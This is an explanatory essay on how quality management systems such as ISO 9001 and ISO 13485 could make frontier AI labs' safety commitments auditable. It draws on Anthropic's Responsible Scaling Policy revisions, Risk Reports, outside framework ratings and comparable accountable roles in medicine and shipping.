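# Quality management systems and the enforcement of AI lab safety commitments

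## What a quality management system is and why it is proposed for AI labs

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, have published safety frameworks. These are policies on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as helping someone build biological weapons. Governments and companies jointly backed publishing such frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

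The lab writes the framework, decides what its terms mean, judges whether it has complied, and chooses how much of the evidence to publish. When a lab announces that a new model stays below one of its danger thresholds, the claim may well be true, but outsiders usually have little evidence beyond the announcement and cannot easily check.

A quality management system (QMS), a standard tool for factories and medical device makers, is the documented set of responsibilities, procedures, records and reviews by which an organisation meets set requirements and corrects itself when it does not. ISO (2015) defines quality narrowly, as the degree to which a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements, so a cheap plastic cup that matches its specification has high quality. A safety commitment is also a requirement, and the proposal is that AI labs use a QMS to meet their commitments.

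### One requirement, followed through a factory

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. A small company that makes these pumps might require, among other things, that each one deliver within 5% of the rate the nurse sets.

A written procedure turns that into specific steps. Before packing a pump, a technician runs it for ten minutes into a beaker on a scale and compares the weight with the expected figure. The procedure also specifies which scale to use, who is trained to do the test and where a failed pump goes. The technician then records the reading, the scale's identity number, the date and their name under the pump's serial number. The company keeps this record even when the pump passes, because without it nobody could later tell a tested pump from an untested one.

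In March an internal auditor, who does not work on the line, pulls forty of these records and notices that the scale's calibration ran out three weeks earlier. Every pump passed since then was checked on a scale whose accuracy had not been verified. The auditor writes this up as a nonconformity, meaning a recorded failure to meet a requirement.

The company now has to hold the pumps in the warehouse, retest them, and decide whether to recall the ones already in hospitals. Its second job is to find out why this happened. The calibration reminder was going to someone who left in January, so the company changes the test software to reject readings from any scale that is overdue for calibration. Three months later, someone checks that the change works. Device makers call this second job corrective and preventive action, or CAPA. At their next scheduled review, top managers see the case, and one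 may ask how many other reminders go to people who have left.

The auditor in this story found a gap in the evidence rather than a faulty pump, and found it early enough for it to be filled. Similarly, an auditor at an AI lab might discover that the safety team ran its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier version of a model than the one the company released. The released model might be safe, but the lab would still have failed to meet its commitment to test it, and without the records the lab might never have noticed.

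### The cycle and the shared clauses

Quality engineers call this loop plan-do-check-act. The company sets the tolerance and writes the procedure (plan), tests pumps and keeps records (do), has an auditor review the files (check), and removes the cause of the problem (act). It then repeats the cycle with the changed procedure. ASQ, an American professional society for quality, describes the cycle as the basis of ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management systems.

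The same loop underlies a family of standards. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), committees that write a management system standard with requirements must use identical clause numbers, clause titles and core text, then add what their subject needs. As a result, the standards for environmental management (ISO 14001) and AI management (ISO/IEC 42001) closely resemble ISO 9001, and a company can run a single system for several of them. BSI's *Annex SL Whitepaper* lists ten shared clauses. The first three cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements.

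| Clause | What the organisation does | In the pump factory |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Works out which internal and external conditions affect its results | Lists the hospitals, regulators and suppliers it depends on |
| 5. Leadership | Puts top management in charge and assigns authority | The chief executive signs the quality policy and names who can stop a shipment |
| 6. Planning | Sets objectives and prepares for what could go wrong | Aims to ship no untested pump; plans for a failed instrument |
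| 7. Support | Provides people, training and controlled documents | Trains technicians; keeps one current version of the procedure |
| 8. Operation | Carries out the work as planned | Tests each pump before packing |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measures, audits and reviews | The auditor pulls records; managers review the findings |
| 10. Improvement | Corrects failures and makes the system work better | Replaces the email reminder with a software lock |

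The newest edition of ISO 9001, published on 16 September 2026, keeps this structure. According to Global ACI, the international authority on accreditation, it puts more weight on leadership, quality culture and accountability.

### Why the medical device standard is the closer model

ISO 9001 suits any organisation. The final draft of its new edition defines its scope as showing that an organisation can consistently meet customer and legal requirements, and raising customer satisfaction (ISO, 2026). ISO 13485, the standard for medical devices, grew out of ISO 9001 but is designed for regulatory use. RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices* describes it as containing all the ISO 9001 clauses except, mainly, those on continuous improvement and customer satisfaction.

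BSI's *The Differences and Similarities between ISO 9001:2015 and ISO 13485:2016 [Part 1]* compares the two standards. ISO 9001 lets an organisation decide which documents it needs, while ISO 13485 still requires it to document key processes and keep a quality manual. Top management can distribute responsibilities as it likes under ISO 9001, but a device maker following ISO 13485 must name a management representative. ISO 9001 also asks for continual improvement, whereas ISO 13485 directs improvement work at keeping the system effective and the device safe. According to Quality Magazine, this last difference exists because a well-intended improvement to a medical device can make it less safe.

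This matters for labs because the people a safety framework protects are mostly not the lab's customers. Customers want a capable, cheap model that rarely refuses requests. A lab with a well-run ISO 9001 system could log complaints about an over-cautious safeguard, loosen the safeguard and record a gain in customer satisfaction. ISO 9001 also covers legal requirements, so this would not excuse breaking the law, but a voluntary commitment is neither a customer nor a legal requirement unless the lab chooses to bring it into the system. The device standard's stricter approach to change also suits an industry that keeps revising its models and frameworks. A duty to maintain safety requires more justification for a change than a general duty to improve, under which almost any revision can pass as an improvement.

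ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, fits AI labs imperfectly. A company that makes pumps knows what they are for, and its regulator has usually reviewed pumps before. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a lab borrowing from the standard would have to decide what "safe for its purpose" means before it could document anything.

### Who writes, who audits and who oversees the auditors

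The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies audit a management system and give written assurance that it meets the standard. DQS, one such body, describes ISO 9001 certification as a two-stage initial audit, followed by periodic surveillance audits and full recertification every three years. An accreditation body, usually a national one, formally recognises that a certification body is competent to do these audits.

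This arrangement covers over a million ISO 9001 certificates across 189 countries, and much of it is voluntary. A company may follow ISO 9001 without seeking a certificate, although laws or contracts require one in some industries. A certification body may also operate without accreditation. ISO recommends that certifiers follow the relevant competence standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but lets them decide whether to have their compliance verified. The company chooses its own certifier. Complaints about a suspected false certificate go first to the certifier that issued it, and ISO offers to help the parties talk but does not guarantee a resolution. A lab would therefore have some room to shop for a favorable certificate, so the certificate's reliability depends heavily on who requires it and on what terms.

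### What "enforceable" means

A commitment is enforceable, in the sense that matters for the rest of this subject, when three conditions hold:

1. The requirement is clear enough that someone could breach it.
2. A breach leaves evidence that someone independent can see.
3. Someone can impose a cost for the breach.

The pump tolerance meets the first condition because it comes with a number and a test. The serial-number records meet the second if an outside auditor or inspector can open them. The third has to come from outside the factory, and in the United States it comes from the Food and Drug Administration. The certification body Amtivo notes that the agency's device rules have incorporated ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. An American device maker that neglects its records is therefore in trouble with a regulator as well as its auditor.

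A QMS mostly supplies the first two conditions. On its own, it provides little of the third beyond internal discipline and the possible loss of a certificate.

### How far the labs already draw on such standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, makes the most direct comparison. It compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management: the general standard (ISO 31000), its adaptation to AI (ISO/IEC 23894), a guide on safety (ISO/IEC Guide 51) and the standard on medical device risk (ISO 14971). It leaves out management system standards because risk management is only one part of what they cover. Its findings are therefore mainly about how labs define and judge risk, and much less about whether labs audit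 themselves or correct failures.

The frameworks did poorly on clarity. Labs tend to describe their thresholds in words, as scenarios to avoid, whereas aviation uses a number, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Labs also seldom explained why they chose a particular threshold. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying that it modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The frameworks also rarely connected test results to the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reader could not tell whether the same tier in two risk areas stood for the same amount of risk. Some of this is excusable, because aviation has decades of flight data and nobody has comparable data for AI-assisted pandemics. A verbal threshold can also be clear enough to tell whether it has been breached, if the lab words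 it carefully.

The frameworks were weaker on evidence. Each lab decided how much to disclose and in what detail, and OpenAI reserved the right to redact or summarise, for example to protect security or intellectual property. Under several frameworks, senior staff reviewed risk evaluations, but the frameworks rarely described what information the reviewers look at or how they compare it with the thresholds. Under ISO 14971, a device maker may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could create hazards. Meta and Anthropic also compared new models with others when deciding how much testing to do, but Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether either lab did such an evaluation. They acknowledge several times that labs may do and record more internally than they publish. That is quite likely true, but internal records don't help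 meet the second condition until someone outside the lab can read them.

Meta tied its risk thresholds to three decisions it can make about a model: stop development, do not release, or release. None of these is a penalty imposed on Meta for skipping the assessment.

General risk standards could also borrow from the labs' frameworks. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all had channels for reporting non-compliance with their frameworks, and some labs had procedures for reporting serious incidents, which the standards do not explicitly address. The standards also rarely include outside stress-testing or quick preliminary tests that trigger deeper ones. But labs have built only some parts of a management system, without the discipline that connects them. For example, most frameworks mention future updates, which a lab could make by weakening its framework, whereas under the standards, an organisation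 should keep improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its arrangements.

### What conformity leaves open

These controls are attractive to borrow because an auditor can check them without first settling what a model might be capable of. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, requires a quality management system (QMS) from providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends chiefly on what a system is used for. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks that duty into four checks. An assessor checks whether top management has issued a formal quality policy, whether the provider keeps controlled, versioned documents for every stage of the system's life, whether it carries out periodic internal audits and records the results, and whether it uses those results to find and fix failures. A competent outsider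 with access to the files could complete all four checks within days, as readily for a frontier lab as for a maker of recruitment software.

The main doubt about quality management systems is that they may not show how an AI system behaves. In the same paper, Buscemi and colleagues separate controls, which establish accountability and traceability, from tests, which provide empirical evidence about behavior. All four of their quality management checks are controls.

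This is deliberate, as the drafting rules of ISO/IEC forbid a management system standard to include "product or service specifications, test methods, performance levels" for what the organisation makes. A QMS secures conformity to stated requirements but does not show that they are sufficient. If a premature baby needed a pump accurate to 2%, the imaginary factory would keep flawless records, pass every audit and still ship a dangerous product, because nothing in the system obliged anyone to find out that 5% was not accurate enough.

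In medicine, other institutions judge whether a device is safe enough. A certificate to ISO 13485 is not regulatory approval, and the device still has to go through whatever assessment each market requires. That judgement is much harder to obtain for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. It also reports that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models, and that some emerging frontier safety practices may undermine established risk management. Without a reliable outside judgement, a lab could run an exemplary QMS and still set its threshold far too high.

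The doubt limits what a QMS can deliver, but the records are still useful. If a model causes serious harm and the records show that the lab fully kept its commitment, then the commitment was inadequate and people know what to change. Without the records, nobody can tell whether the lab broke its commitment or the commitment set a bad threshold. The danger is that a hurried reader or legislator may take a QMS certificate to mean that the model is safe.

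## Writing a safety commitment so that a breach can be shown

A promise to develop AI responsibly cannot go directly into a quality management system, because no event would clearly break it. Someone first has to turn it into a requirement, as the pump company did when it replaced "accurate" with "within 5% of the rate the nurse sets". This is harder to do for AI safety than for a pump's accuracy, and labs have sometimes had good reasons for leaving their commitments vague.

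### From promise to requirement

A requirement that an auditor can use settles seven points:

1. Which models it covers, including those that only the lab's own staff or contractors use.
2. What condition must hold, in words that would lead two competent people with the same facts to the same answer.
3. What evidence the lab keeps, down to the exact version of the model it tested.
4. Which named person owns the requirement.
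5. When it falls due.
6. Which decision has to wait until the condition holds, such as starting a training run, giving staff access or releasing the model.
7. Who may grant an exception, for how long, and what they have to write down.

The sixth point, that a decision must wait for the test, is easy to leave out. Without it, a lab can miss a test, note this in a file and sell the model anyway. The seventh, an official way to make exceptions, is needed even though it looks like a loophole. Emergencies happen, and staff who can't make exceptions officially will make them unofficially and leave no record.

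### A commitment that anyone can check

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report states how much catastrophic risk the company thinks its models pose after accounting for its safeguards.

Most of the seven points are there. The report covers every model that is publicly available on a "coverage date", which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers some internal models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. The deadline is set in months, so anyone can check whether it was met.

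Anthropic has met this commitment so far. It published the first report in February 2026, under a policy that took effect on 24 February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second report followed on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. The second report therefore came out within six months of the first, and its coverage ended exactly 30 days before publication.

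The commitment still has gaps. Apart from the autonomous research models, it covers an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. Outsiders have no way to contest that determination. The policy also doesn't stop Anthropic from releasing models while a report is overdue.

A report published on time can still be wrong. Anthropic's February report did not consider contractor platforms as a source of risk, although contractors had been chatting there with models whose bioweapon filters were off. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web. An auditor who checked only dates would have passed the February report. The recurring deadline still helped, because it gave Anthropic a fixed occasion to publish the correction.

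### Making a "strong argument" auditable

The same policy sets a much softer standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

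Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard for these weapons continuously but does not guarantee it. It commits to making strong arguments of this kind only in an appendix, and only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay development until it has one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, it will match their safeguards. Neither rule applies when some competitors are careful and others are not.

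Even where the standard is binding, "strong" and "significantly" are open to dispute. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, citing significant problems with its analytical rigour. METR could explain why it considered the argument weak, but it could not show a breach, because nobody had specified how strong an argument had to be.

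The weapons standard could become an auditable requirement along these lines. The figures are placeholders that a lab would have to justify.

| Point | Rewritten requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every model above the weapons threshold that customers, contractors or staff can reach, including copies with the filters off |
| Condition | An outside panel, which the lab does not choose alone, signs a statement that the written argument deals with both misuse and theft, and that 500 hours of attempts found no general way around the safeguards |
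| Evidence | The argument, the model's version number, the test logs, the panel's statement and any dissent |
| Owner | One named executive |
| Deadline | Before first access, then every six months and within 30 days of any change to the safeguards |
| Blocked decision | Access for anyone outside the test team |
| Exception | The board only, in writing, for at most 30 days, with public notice within a week |

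An auditor who knows no biology could check this, because the panel judges the argument and the auditor checks only that the panel did so in time and for the right model. If the panel signed on 9 May but the access log shows contractors using the model on 2 May, the lab is in breach.

But the rewriting has drawbacks. Five hundred hours without a successful attack is only a proxy for "not significantly more likely", and a lab could tune its safeguards to the panel's favourite methods. A checklist also covers only what its writer thought of, and someone drafting one in early 2026 might well have forgotten the contractor platforms too.

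Some numbers also turn out to be impossible to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling took a model to a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer. The next version of the policy dropped the figure. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, partly because the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. So some of the vagueness arose because precise rules had not worked.

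The shortage of reviewers is another obstacle. Anthropic describes outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment, since no well-established organisations do this work. A lab would probably do best to keep both the open-ended argument, for the panel to read, and the auditable requirement, as a minimum.

Anthropic has shown that it can write a precise safety goal. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, included one for finding ways around its own weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal as set in February 2026 was that, by 1 January 2027, an internal method would do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws), and a report would compare the two. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. The goal had a clear condition, a deadline and a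 requirement for evidence. But the company says that Roadmap goals are not hard commitments, so missing this one would not have been a breach.

### How the labs' wording compares

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of labs' wording. Working at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, the researchers graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". One researcher first scored risk governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

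| | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
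| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Amazon also scored 18% overall, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The bottom row of the table describes an imaginary framework that combines the best existing wording on each criterion. Its governance score is the most encouraging figure here, because the companies have between them already written most of what a good governance section needs, though no single company has included all of it.

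Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately aspirational benchmark, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. They graded whether a commitment appears in the text, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati technology company G42. Anthropic has since rewritten the graded text, which was version 2.2. A one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little, but the finding that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments doesn't depend on exact scores.

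OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how tightly their wording binds them. In the text that Stelling and colleagues graded, OpenAI required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable before it would track it. An auditor could ask to see how OpenAI had applied each criterion to a risk it left out, although OpenAI did not explain its exclusions in the framework. Google DeepMind was the only company to include all four risk areas that the graders looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But it relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that writes this complies whether it updates or not, and the phrase doesn't specify who decides whether an update is necessary.

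### Which version the auditor applies

Once a lab has a usable requirement, it has to control the document that contains it. Document control means someone with authority approves each version before use, every version has a number and a date, staff work from the current version, and the company keeps the old ones. In the pump factory, this prevents a technician from testing against last year's tolerance using an outdated printout taped to the bench.

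Change control governs how one version replaces another. Suppose a production manager who is behind schedule wants to widen a pump's tolerance from 5% to 8%. Someone has to write down the reason, show that patients would still be safe, decide what happens to pumps already in testing, and get approval from a person who isn't responsible for the schedule.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under five months:

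| Version | In force from (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Complete rewrite; introduces Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
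| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated research threshold again; adds the 30-day coverage rule; narrows who sees unredacted reports |

An auditor would normally apply the text in force on the day of the act. For the February Risk Report, the auditor would check whether all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version, and for the August report, whether at least 200 employees did. Anthropic makes this possible by keeping old versions of the text online, most of them with marked-up comparisons. It still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

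The coverage rule is a harder case. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance 37 days before it published the August report, which used the full allowance by stopping at 15 July. Under the previous text, that report would probably have been incomplete. The company reasonably explains that a thorough report is hard to finish if it must cover the previous week's events. But an auditor should still ask whether the August report was likely to breach the old rule when Anthropic changed it.

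Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. This is respectable document control, but the change control is weaker because the public may get no advance notice, the Trust can't veto the text, and nobody has to show that a change leaves people at least as well protected as before.

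In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It could report such a small breach only because the rule specified a number. The company then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That may well have been the right decision, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would also extend it. Only a record of the reasoning helps an outsider tell the two cases apart.

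Other companies leave less of a record. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

### How the commitment to pause disappeared

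Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that language and moved some demanding future measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

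Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports a second reason. Crossing a danger threshold triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The rewritten weapons requirement above would have the same problem. An auditor should therefore rely less on a lab's own measurements when crossing the threshold would place a greater burden on the lab.

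The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

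Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were critical at first. They argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the release will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adopting the new transparency measures. They think Anthropic could have committed to more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

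Williams and Freund's overall view became more favourable on closer reading. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that admits its constraints to one that retains a promise it won't honour. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining why the company decided to proceed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

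The case for honesty is persuasive, but the old text was easier to enforce. If a critic had identified a model that lacked a required safeguard, Anthropic would have had to pause, publicly invoke the footnote or be in breach. Under version 3.4, outside the scenarios in the appendix, the company "would strongly consider pausing", and nobody can show that it didn't consider pausing strongly enough.

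A quality management system would not have prevented any of this. The company wrote, numbered, published and explained a new version, so an auditor would have found the paperwork in order. From 24 February, the auditor would have had no pause commitment to check. A quality management system requires a company to follow its written commitments, but the company can amend them. Stricter change control could slow this down, for instance by requiring 90 days' notice before any weakening or keeping the old rule in force for models already in training. But a board that adopts these rules can also repeal them, so they hold only if someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a large customer, has to agree to the change.

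On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This suggests that a lab may pause without a written rule forcing it to, but the pause isn't enforceable, because it ends when the company is satisfied with its own progress. Reports also differ on what was paused. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases.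 Those are different decisions, and a controlled requirement would name each one it blocks.

Amodei also announced a commitment that is closer to a requirement. Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. An auditor with access to the usage logs could check whether Anthropic had waited. Deciding which models advance the frontier is harder, and for now Anthropic makes that decision itself.

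## Naming the people who answer for a commitment

In the rewritten weapons requirement, the owner was "one named executive". Naming an executive achieves little unless that person can understand the evidence and can hold back the release without losing their job. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the record behind a decision can change nothing, the name on it is "decoration". Other industries have appointed people to such roles for decades and have given them very different powers.

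### Four established roles

ISO 13485 requires the pump company to appoint one of its own managers as management representative. The representative reports to top management on how well the quality management system works, promotes awareness of the requirements among staff, and makes sure that the company documents its processes. The representative would have to tell the chief executive about the calibration lapse, but could hold the pumps in the warehouse only if the company had separately granted that power.

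If the company sells pumps in the European Union, Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation also requires it to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person must ensure that the company checks its devices properly before releasing them, keeps the technical file up to date and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

The EU has a stricter arrangement for medicines. A manufacturer can't release a batch for sale until a Qualified Person has certified in a register that the company made and checked it as the law and the product's authorisation require. Without that certification the batch stays in quarantine, and the Qualified Person doesn't have to persuade anyone to keep it there.

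Shipping companies have a designated person ashore largely because of a disaster that came after managers ignored warnings. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on land had dismissed the request. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, mandatory for the first classes of ship since 1998, requires each company to designate someone on land who monitors the safety of its ships and has direct access to the highest level of management. The captain keeps overriding authority to make safety decisions on board.

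| | Management representative | Person responsible for regulatory compliance | Qualified Person | Designated person ashore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Top management chooses a manager | The manufacturer; small firms may use an outsider who is permanently available | The manufacturer, as a condition of its licence | The shipping company |
| Qualifications | General competence only | A relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | Normally a four-year degree in pharmacy or a related science, and two years' practice | None in the Code; separate guidance suggests relevant education or experience at sea |
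| Power to stop a release | None in the standard | Must ensure checks before release, but has no express veto | Yes | None over sailing; can go straight to the top |
| Protection from dismissal | None in the standard | The company may not disadvantage the person for doing the job properly | None in the EU directive | None in the Code |
| Personal liability | None in the standard | Depends on national law | National penalties; authorities may suspend the person during proceedings | Depends on national law |

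Of the four roles, the Qualified Person has the strongest power and the person responsible for regulatory compliance has the strongest protection. None has both, but an AI lab could create a role that does.

A lab would find it harder to copy the profession behind the Qualified Person. Someone with that qualification can move to another manufacturer, and may lose the right to practise after signing off a bad batch, so refusing an employer is often safer. The Qualified Person also checks each batch against a regulator-approved specification. A lab's safety officer has no licence to lose and no approved specification to check against, and may have to judge whether an argument is "strong".

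### When the chief executive is liable

American food and drug law can also make executives criminally liable even if they never held a designated safety role. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and wrote to Park about Baltimore. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. In March 1972 inspectors found that conditions had improved but rodents were still contaminating food. Prosecutors charged Park personally, a jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $250.

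The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors have to show that an executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the executive failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the executive intended the violation or even knew about it. An executive who was powerless to prevent or correct it has a defence. The penalty can be much heavier than Park's. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak, and an appeal court upheld the sentences.

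The doctrine ties liability to authority, whatever the job title. Park was liable even though he had delegated the cleaning, because he kept the power to insist on it. Under such a rule, a chief executive who appointed a safety officer but kept control of releases could still be liable. Because ignorance is no defence, executives have a reason to look for problems. But capable people may refuse a job in which someone else's mistake could give them a criminal record. The doctrine applies to food and drug law and some similar statutes, none of which makes it an offence to break a voluntary AI safety framework.

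### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The nearest equivalent at a frontier lab is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a role that Williams and Freund trace back to the first version of the company's policy. Anthropic lists six duties in the current version. The officer:

1. proposes updates to the policy;
2. approves development and deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments;
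3. reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy;
4. oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources;
5. receives and deals with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
6. makes judgement calls on what the policy means.

When the officer and the chief executive approve a Risk Report, they also decide what the company does next, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, plays a major part in the decision to proceed. This argument deserves closer scrutiny because any lab could use it to excuse almost anything. But the officer makes the judgement calls on applying the policy, which would include whether the argument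 played a major part.

The officer has broad authority but little protection compared with the older roles. The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and sets no qualifications, term of office or special safeguard against dismissal. It also does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve a release, so either can block it, but a chief executive who can replace the officer can get around the officer's veto.

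In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder understands the evidence and is harder to push aside than a hired compliance manager, but one with a large stake in the company also has more to gain from a release.

The second and fifth duties conflict. Suppose an employee reports that a release in March skipped a required test. The officer approved that release, perhaps after deciding that the policy didn't require the test. The same officer now receives the complaint and, however honest, is the person least able to judge it fairly.

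Anthropic has anticipated part of this problem. Staff can send a report to people other than the officer, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient has to be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

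These safeguards work better against misconduct than against ordinary mistakes. The employee in the example thinks a test is missing but may not know that the officer's interpretation is the reason, so nobody treats the report as a complaint about the officer. The alternative executive may work for the chief executive, who shares responsibility for the decision. The outside reviewer could notice the missing test, but the review covers procedure, not whether the officer's judgement was sound. Barring anyone who approved a decision from investigating complaints about it would solve most of this problem.

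### Who decides at the other labs

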